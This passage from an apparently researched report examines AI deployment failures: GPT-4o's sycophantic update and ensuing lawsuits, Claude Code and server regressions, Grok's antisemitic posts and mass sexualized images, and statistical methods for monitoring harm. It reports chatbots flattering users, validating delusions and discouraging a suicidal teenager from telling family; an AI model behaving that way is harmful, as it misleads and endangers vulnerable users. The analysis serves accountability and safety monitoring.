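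Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes some more serious examples. When a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user said that after an hour of conversation, the chatbot had insisted they were a messenger from God. People shared the most startling replies, and some had set out to provoke them, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way.

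OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem quickly because it required no new training. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because a sudden switch across the whole service could have caused new faults.

### What made the model sycophantic?

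OpenAI was firm that the update was noticeably more sycophantic than its predecessor and that it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company was much less certain which change caused the problem. Its "early assessment" was that each may have contributed, and it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

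A company can weaken a reward signal by adding another one, even if it leaves the first signal's weight unchanged. In the earlier example of the unready novel, the flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once user approval has more than 4/7 of the total weight, or about 57%. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 1 and the existing signals of user approval have a combined weight of 1. Approval then has half the total, and the honest reply scores higher. If the company adds a ratings signal with a weight of 0.5, approval has 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%, and the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

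The evidence on the other changes is weaker. OpenAI had seen users' stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly. It also listed fresher data among the changes but did not explain how that could make a model more flattering.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams that examined what went into HH found that its training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This conclusion is more definite than OpenAI's suspicion and consistent with it. However, neither account describes training the same model without the ratings signal to see whether the flattery goes away, which would settle the matter.

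The system prompt may also have been a cause. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The success of Sunday's new prompt doesn't prove him right, because a prompt can restrain a habit whether it came from training or from an earlier prompt.

### Why did each check let the update through?

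| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the best of the candidates | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| Vibe checks | Some testers uneasy | OpenAI gave the testers' impressions less weight than the numbers |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Flattery can improve both measures |

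The missing sycophancy test is the hardest gap to excuse. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

Such a test would not have needed many prompts, because sycophancy, unlike the rarest harms, is common enough to measure in a few hundred replies. Suppose the old version flattered users in 20% of replies to a set of prompts and the new one in 30%. By the formula given earlier for A/B tests, about 290 replies from each version would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The choice of prompts would still matter. A test of whether the model agrees with false statements about mathematics could miss a model that rejects those statements but praises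 users excessively.

The A/B test may have worked exactly as OpenAI designed it. It measured whether people liked HH, and the people in the test did. Those who complained after the rollout were OpenAI's most vocal users, so their complaints don't prove that the average user disliked the update. Users may also enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

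Another possible explanation is that OpenAI was rushing. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and that two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts could have made managers less willing to listen to doubts. But more time for the existing tests would probably not have exposed the problem with HH, since none of them measured it.

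### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released in late March, so GG again became the default model for hundreds of millions of people a day. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, and it presumably was more balanced than HH. But after HH failed, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

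The rollback therefore removed the worst version but did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI described the thumbs-based reward as an addition in the April update, yet GG, the March version, was already too sycophantic. Either the new reward was only part of the cause, or user feedback had already influenced GG in another way. The second is plausible, because OpenAI also wrote that it generally uses thumbs ratings when it teaches its models how to behave.

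The timing of the known cases also suggests that the harm was not limited to HH, the April update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They describe the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

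### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and an A/B test looked good. Under such a rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped the release of HH in April. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

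Outsiders had little way to check whether OpenAI kept these promises. According to a Georgetown Law brief, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also quotes the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies train models.

As one remedy, OpenAI said in its first statement that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help against flattery that people soon tire of, but much less when a user grows attached to a flattering chatbot and stays satisfied with it for months. HH had already raised the share of people who came back each day, so a measure that only covers a longer period could reward the same fault.

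### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab also found that it handled simulated crises significantly better, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

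Some users found the safer model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but within days it agreed to keep the old model for paying customers. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become more of a friend again. Customers could soon choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky".

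The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, in his message, Turley said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and warned that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The goal shows that six months after HH, the company still had a strong reason to prefer versions that bring people back. It is not evidence of harm, since people also return to a product because it is useful, and OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

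OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this could be 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had several hundred million daily users, as the New York Times reported, the number was several times higher. A live podcast with Altman received thousands of messages about the model, and some users tried to build their own copies.

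By then OpenAI had taken users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Users' preferences were again influencing the product, but through requests and protests instead of a reward signal. Letting people choose warmth is safer than imposing it on everyone, but the people most drawn to an agreeable chatbot may be the ones it can harm most.

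### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company afterwards acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In November, two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of teenagers and adults, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). There are now dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California judges have combined many of them into a single proceeding.

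Some of these plaintiffs cite OpenAI's own statements as evidence against it. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes the company's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. OpenAI was describing the update it had just withdrawn, so the admission is more relevant to conversations during the few days that update was live than to conversations with other versions of GPT-4o.

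Florida became the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic to keep people in longer conversations, because these give the company training data and sell subscriptions. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence, since many questions deserve a yes and the complaint gives no comparable figure for a chatbot that isn't sycophantic. The state also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT had agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. These figures are stronger evidence of sycophancy, but Brooks is an extreme case.

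The main dispute is over whether OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be sycophantic. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models for years, and OpenAI's own rules prohibited it, but Florida calls it a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. OpenAI may not have set out to make ChatGPT flatter users, but the April decision supports the more modest charge that it heard objections from its own specialists and still chose the version that brought people back most often.

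Later in June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that several states were investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating. New York's subpoena specifically covered user engagement and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. Because the suits rest largely on what OpenAI told the public, the states might win without proving how many people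 a particular update harmed.

Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. It alleges that ChatGPT's human-like design makes children emotionally dependent on it, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). The attorney general said that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, as OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reported. Ten states have now sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. California has also sued, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by experimental OpenAI agents in July 2026.

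OpenAI replied to the October suits that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people go further than those of many competitors. It wants states to regulate the whole industry rather than single out one company. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and all the incidents in the October suits may predate it, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). But Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and Oregon alleges that they are easy to bypass.

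In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Neither Bernard and Hendrix in October nor OPB in November reported a ruling on whether ChatGPT's sycophancy caused harm, so the allegations remain untested.

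### How much harm did the update add?

The case is strong evidence that, in this one decision, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers from users than to an objection from its own specialists. OpenAI concedes this, and the employees who spoke to the New York Times give much the same account. The update also made a harmful kind of behaviour more common, but how many people it hurt is unknown.

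HH was the default for only about four of the roughly 130 days between GG's release in late March and GPT-5's release on 7 August. If both versions had been equally dangerous per day and use had stayed constant, HH would account for about 3% of the harm in that period. HH would have to have been about 30 times as dangerous per day as GG to account for half. These estimates assume GG was the default on all the other days and leave out any smaller changes OpenAI made to it.

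The nearly 50 crises that the reporters found can't show whether the update caused more of them, because the reporters searched for such cases and, among so many users, some would have had a crisis in any month, whichever version they were using. OpenAI had no count of its own to compare them with. Its investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The estimates OpenAI published in October 2025, including one that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, cover conversations after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o.

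OpenAI could still learn more from its own records. It could run HH and GG on the same conversations from April 2025, as it now does with new models and past traffic, and count how often each version endorsed a delusion or a dangerous plan. It could also compare what later happened to people who did and didn't receive HH in the A/B test, although a small test would reveal little about the rarest harms. The investigations and lawsuits may force OpenAI to release some of these records.

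## How do small product changes add up to large failures?

A chatbot can get worse without any change to its weights, the numbers set in training, because companies keep changing its settings, system prompt and surrounding software. A change that is harmless alone may do damage when combined with another change, or with a user habit that the tests didn't cover. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes made GPT-4o sycophantic, though those changes were to its training.

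### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a review of what went wrong published on 23 April, Anthropic attributed the problems to three separate changes.

| Change | Aim | Tests before release | Effect | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Avoid long waits that made the screen seem frozen | Slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
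| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | Make it faster and cheaper to resume a session | Passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff | A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session | 26 March to 10 April |
| Replies limited to 25 words between actions and 100 at the end, unless the task needed more | Make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy | Several weeks of internal tests found no loss | Worse coding, by 3% on one later test | 16 to 20 April |

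Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort as a deliberate trade-off, which it later called wrong. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default.

As Claude works, it writes out its reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made a particular edit. With the change of 26 March, Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back from a long break. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn that followed, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also stopped Anthropic's servers from reusing work they had already done on the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner, a complaint that seemed unrelated to forgetfulness.

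These faults wasted people's time and left them with worse code, and Anthropic reported no injuries from them. But a company would have the same trouble detecting a change that made its chatbot worse at responding to suicidal users. That change might well be harder to detect, because someone in distress may not recognise a bad answer the way a programmer notices failing code.

### Why the complaints looked like random variation

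Between 4 March and 20 April, one change was active alone on 29 days, two overlapped for 12 days, and none was active for six days in the middle of April. During the overlap, a programmer who kept the default setting and returned after a long break got both faults, while one who had chosen high effort and worked without a break got neither, so the two would have described the product very differently.

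Anthropic started to investigate in early March, before two of the three faults existed. At first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose users complain about 5% of sessions, and a bug doubles that rate to 10% in the one session in ten that includes a long break. The overall complaint rate rises only to 5.5%, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Comparing sessions with and without a long break would reveal the doubling, but someone would first have to suspect that the breaks mattered.

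Two unrelated experiments made the caching bug even harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic and involved how messages queue on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

A fault that is rare across all sessions can still dominate one person's experience. Anthropic described returning to an old session as a "corner case", but some people normally worked this way. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the software developer Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

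Outsiders found some of the symptoms in their own records. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms closely match the three causes it gives. InfoQ also quotes a user who said that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated process it may not show until several tasks later.

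### The server faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes three overlapping bugs in the servers that run its models. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work among its servers greatly increased that share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

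The routine change did harm only because of the earlier bug, which had gone unnoticed for over three weeks while it was small. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The system tended to send a user's next messages to the same server, so some people had a persistently worse product while others noticed nothing.

Engineers exposed another of the bugs by making a repair. In December 2024 they found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word fragment, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they took to be the underlying fault, a mismatch between calculations at different levels of precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable fragments, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This fault appeared or disappeared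 depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

The remaining bug, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, was easier to recognise. Anthropic's benchmarks still didn't detect the general decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the server change.

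Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but about half a year later its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The new faults were in the product around the model, not in the servers, so a test that could distinguish a working server from a broken one might not have caught them.

### The arithmetic of interactions

A product with ten on/off settings has 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of settings and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If a company starts with everything off and tests each setting alone, it covers 11 combinations, including the starting point, and leaves 1,013 untested.

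The number of possible combinations is usually less of a problem than it sounds, because most settings don't affect each other. Engineers can also cover every pair of settings with few tests. For ten settings, six well-chosen combinations are enough for every pair to appear with both on, both off, and each on without the other. But some faults depend on more than two conditions. Simplifying a little, the caching bug appeared only if the change was live, the session had been idle, and neither of the two experiments was hiding the fault. That is one of the 16 combinations of four conditions, and a plan that covers only pairs could easily miss it.

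A/B tests that run at the same time can miss interactions for another reason. Suppose two new features are harmless alone but together double a harm, from 0.07% of users to 0.14%. The company tests each feature on its own random 10% of users. Only a tenth of the people who have one feature also have the other, so the rate of harm in each test group is:

**0.9 × 0.07% + 0.1 × 0.14% = 0.077%**

The company would need about 2.4 million users per group to detect this increase, by the formula given earlier for A/B tests. With 10% of users in each test, that requires a platform of 24 million people. If both features pass and go to everyone, the harm doubles. The company could have compared people who had both features with people who had neither, and would have needed only about 34,000 in each group. Since 1% of users are in both tests, a platform of 3.4 million would be big enough. The company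 would need more users to check 45 pairs while avoiding false alarms.

### The instructions that made Grok echo extremists

Unlike the Claude failures, which were hard to see, Grok's were public from the start. Grok replies publicly on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time, when users mention its account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI update accidentally restored instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account's replies, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

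xAI ran experiments that included removing instructions, and identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending the "politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Matching the tone produces a friendly reply in a thread about football, but more hatred in a thread already full of it. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to set aside its core values to engage users, and to reinforce whatever views people had already expressed in a thread. Grok's reply then became part of the thread and could influence the next reply.

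The restored lines may not have been the only cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so two sets of instructions pushed Grok in the same direction within days. On 12 July, Musk wrote in a post included in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. His explanation and xAI's can both be right, because instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write. xAI's explanation includes no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed.

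### How many images did Grok make?

A December 2025 update to Grok let people edit images by posting a request on X. On 31 December, Elon Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests then rose sharply. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times).

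The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualized images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 12,995 as sexualized. Scaled up, that share gives about three million sexualized images, including those of men and children. The earlier figure of 6,700 an hour is researcher Genevieve Oh's count over one day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The three estimates average about 200,000, 270,000 and 160,000 images a day, which is close given their different definitions and dates.

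None of them counts victims or shows whether the people pictured consented. The centre also counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualized. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the estimate as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is more definite than the sample supports.

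### How the abuse spread

Someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person used to need a special tool, a photograph, and somewhere to publish the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that replying once to a woman's photograph on X could provide all three. The reply also showed other users which wording worked, which they would not have seen in a private chatbot conversation.

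The requests suggest that users copied each other. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the research organisation CIR, examined 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. But CIR had searched by keyword, which makes any sample look more alike, and a few prolific accounts repeating themselves would produce the same pattern. Musk's post and news coverage also spread the idea. To isolate the effect of visible replies, X would have had to hide them for a random group of users and see whether that group made fewer requests.

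X's usual measures gave it little commercial reason for alarm. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images.

X restricted Grok's image creation in steps. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. According to Futurism, X said on 14 January that nobody could use the account to put real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such images across Grok in places where they were illegal. X didn't name those places, according to the broadcaster DW. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private.

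The problem shrank but persisted. Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image, and confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05%, in which a user asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and got one. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person shown. Both figures are far below January's 41% to 65%, but they aren't directly comparable with that range because the later study counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled and couldn't include images that had since disappeared, perhaps because X had removed them.

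Three-quarters of the later cases combined two or more kinds of edit, such as opening a shirt, making the fabric transparent or turning the person round. Many of these edits look innocent on their own, so a filter that checks each request separately can let them all through. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation. Of the 839 people involved, the 170 who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active averaged about 34 each. Acting against repeat offenders could therefore have prevented many of the remaining cases.

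Regulators are asking whether X assessed the danger before it introduced the feature. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission announced a similar inquiry on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). DW reported that a senior official told reporters there were grounds to believe X had made no specific assessment when it rolled out Grok's functions. Canada's privacy commissioner has already concluded that the deepfakes broke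 the country's privacy law, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in June in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

### What the remedies cost

Removing instructions one at a time led xAI to the three lines and showed Anthropic that its length limit had hurt coding. The method can mislead when instructions interact. If two lines cause harm only in combination, removing either one stops it, so each can seem harmful on its own. If either line is enough to cause the harm, removing just one changes nothing, and tests of single lines miss both.

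Testing also takes many attempts when effects are small. Detecting a fall from 70% to 67% in the share of tasks solved takes about 3,800 tasks per version by the A/B formula, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Testing a 30-line prompt in full and then with each line removed in turn would take about 118,000 attempts per model. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to continue testing the effect of individual lines. This should catch more faults of this size if the evaluations measure the affected ability.

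During a soak period, a change runs for a limited group before the company releases it more widely. The caching bug was live for 15 days, so a two-week soak might have caught it, but a two-day soak probably would not have. But running ten changes one at a time for two weeks each takes 20 weeks. If the soak periods overlap, the company is again trying to separate several faults at once.

Gradual rollout limits the damage a change can do while the company is still learning its effects. If the caching change had gone to 5% of users first, the other 95% would have avoided the bug during that stage. Gradual rollout doesn't guarantee detection, though. Anthropic was already deploying changes to small groups first in 2025, and that didn't catch the server bugs. It also means more versions are live at once, which makes complaints harder to interpret unless the company records which changes each user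 had. Telling users about changes would help too. InfoQ quotes one critic who thought it deceptive to change a system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old one.

Anthropic intends to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that could trade off against intelligence. The rule saves time on harmless changes, but it works only if engineers know in advance which ones are harmless. Engineers saw the caching change as an efficiency improvement, and the 2025 server change was routine, so both might have escaped the extra checks. A safer rule would cover any change to what the model reads or which server handles a request, even if nobody expects users to notice.

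More of Anthropic's staff will also use the exact public version of Claude Code. This is easy to do, and it removes differences between the staff and public versions, such as the internal message experiment. But fewer people will try out new features before release, and employees may not work the way customers do. If few of them return to day-old sessions, they can still miss a bug in those sessions.

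None of these methods was essential for Grok's images, because anyone who looked at the account in early January could see the problem. A limited rollout would have produced fewer images but still harmed the women in them. Before release, X needed to consider what people would do with a public tool for altering strangers' photographs, and to be ready to switch it off. Eight days passed between Musk's post and the first restriction, and slower releases would not have shortened that delay. A company that delays every change also delays urgent fixes, so it needs a faster route for changes that only remove a dangerous function.

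## How do platforms detect rising harm in their own traffic?

Grok's posts on X in January 2026 were public, but most harm on a chatbot platform happens in private conversations, and staff are unlikely to find it by reading a few of them. To detect it, a company samples its traffic, measures something in it, compares the result with an earlier period and decides how large a difference should raise an alarm.

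There is little evidence that such monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers and industry documents. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, and only nine tested the monitoring on a live system. Software does much of the detecting, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, finding the cause of an alarm and deciding how to respond.

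### Choosing a sample

A random sample of conversations includes a larger share of heavy users than a random sample of users does. Someone who has 50 conversations a week is 50 times as likely to appear in the sample of conversations as someone who has one. If heavy users run into more harm per conversation, the overall rate of harm per conversation can rise simply because they became more active.

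Detecting rare harms takes large samples, as it does in A/B tests. If 0.07% of users have a problem, a random sample of 10,000 users will include only about seven who have it. A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, then giving each one less weight when estimating the overall rate. This only helps with harms that the filter used to flag suspicious conversations can recognise.

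### Has the mix of messages changed?

What people type is the easiest thing to monitor, because nobody has to judge whether the answers were good. For categories such as topic or language, companies often use the population stability index, a measure that lenders use to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones:

**index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)**

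Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If all other uses are grouped into one category, writing contributes (0.21 − 0.34) × ln(0.21 ÷ 0.34), or 0.063, to the population stability index, and everything else contributes 0.023, for a total of 0.086. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial one. A fall of more than a third in what had been a very common use would therefore not count as substantial. Splitting "everything else" into finer categories could raise the index above 0.1, so the result depends partly on how the categories are drawn.

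The rule also ignores sample size, a weakness that *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses. Even when nothing has changed, two samples of 100 messages each produce an index above about 0.08 one time in twenty. With a million messages in each sample, the index exceeds about 0.000008 equally often. On a large platform almost any difference is statistically significant, so the company has to decide how large a change matters.

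For quantities such as conversation length, the usual tool is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 60% of conversations ended within five messages last month and 52% did this month. If the gap is smaller at every other length, the test statistic is 0.08. With 1,000 conversations from each month, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.06 only one time in twenty, so the change is probably real. With 200 from each month, that threshold rises to 0.14, so a gap of 0.08 is weak evidence of a change.

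Neither test detects a new subject that fits an existing category. Embeddings can help. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a monitoring method for language models that make decisions, measures how far each new input lies from its nearest neighbours in a pool of normal inputs. If people suddenly start asking about a new drug, their messages will probably lie further from that pool than usual, even if the company still files them under "health".

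### Why a change in inputs need not mean harm

A shift from requests for cover letters to requests for recipes could set off all three tests without hurting anyone. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, because needless alarms cause delays and make a model much more expensive to run.

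Harm can also rise while the inputs stay the same. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's answers within days, and a test that tracked only users' questions could have missed the change. Input tests are most useful for deciding when to revisit the offline evaluations. For example, a company that never tested its model on divorce questions should discover that gap when those questions multiply.

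If the right answers are available, a company can also monitor its model's errors. *WATCH* (2025) runs two monitors, one for the inputs alone and one for the model's errors after adjusting for ordinary changes in inputs. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the model to handle. If only the second does, the link between inputs and right answers has probably changed. This method suits hospitals better than chatbot companies, which rarely learn whether a chatbot's advice was right.

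### An alarm for small but lasting changes

A company that monitors harm directly still has to decide whether a bad week reflects a real increase in harm or chance. Repeating a one-off statistical test every day produces too many false alarms, as it does in an A/B test. Monitoring also has no planned end date, so the alarm rule has to work for months or years.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic solution that adds up small excesses until they amount to something. Suppose a platform normally gets 100 flags a day per million users, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company wants to catch a lasting rise to 110. It sets a reference level halfway between the two, at 105, and keeps a running total:

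**new total = old total + today's flags − 105, or 0 if the result is negative**

The company raises an alarm when the total passes 50. In this invented example the rate rises on day 3.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per million users | 104 | 97 | 112 | 109 | 113 | 106 | 116 | 111 | 108 | 117 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 31 | 37 | 40 | 52 |

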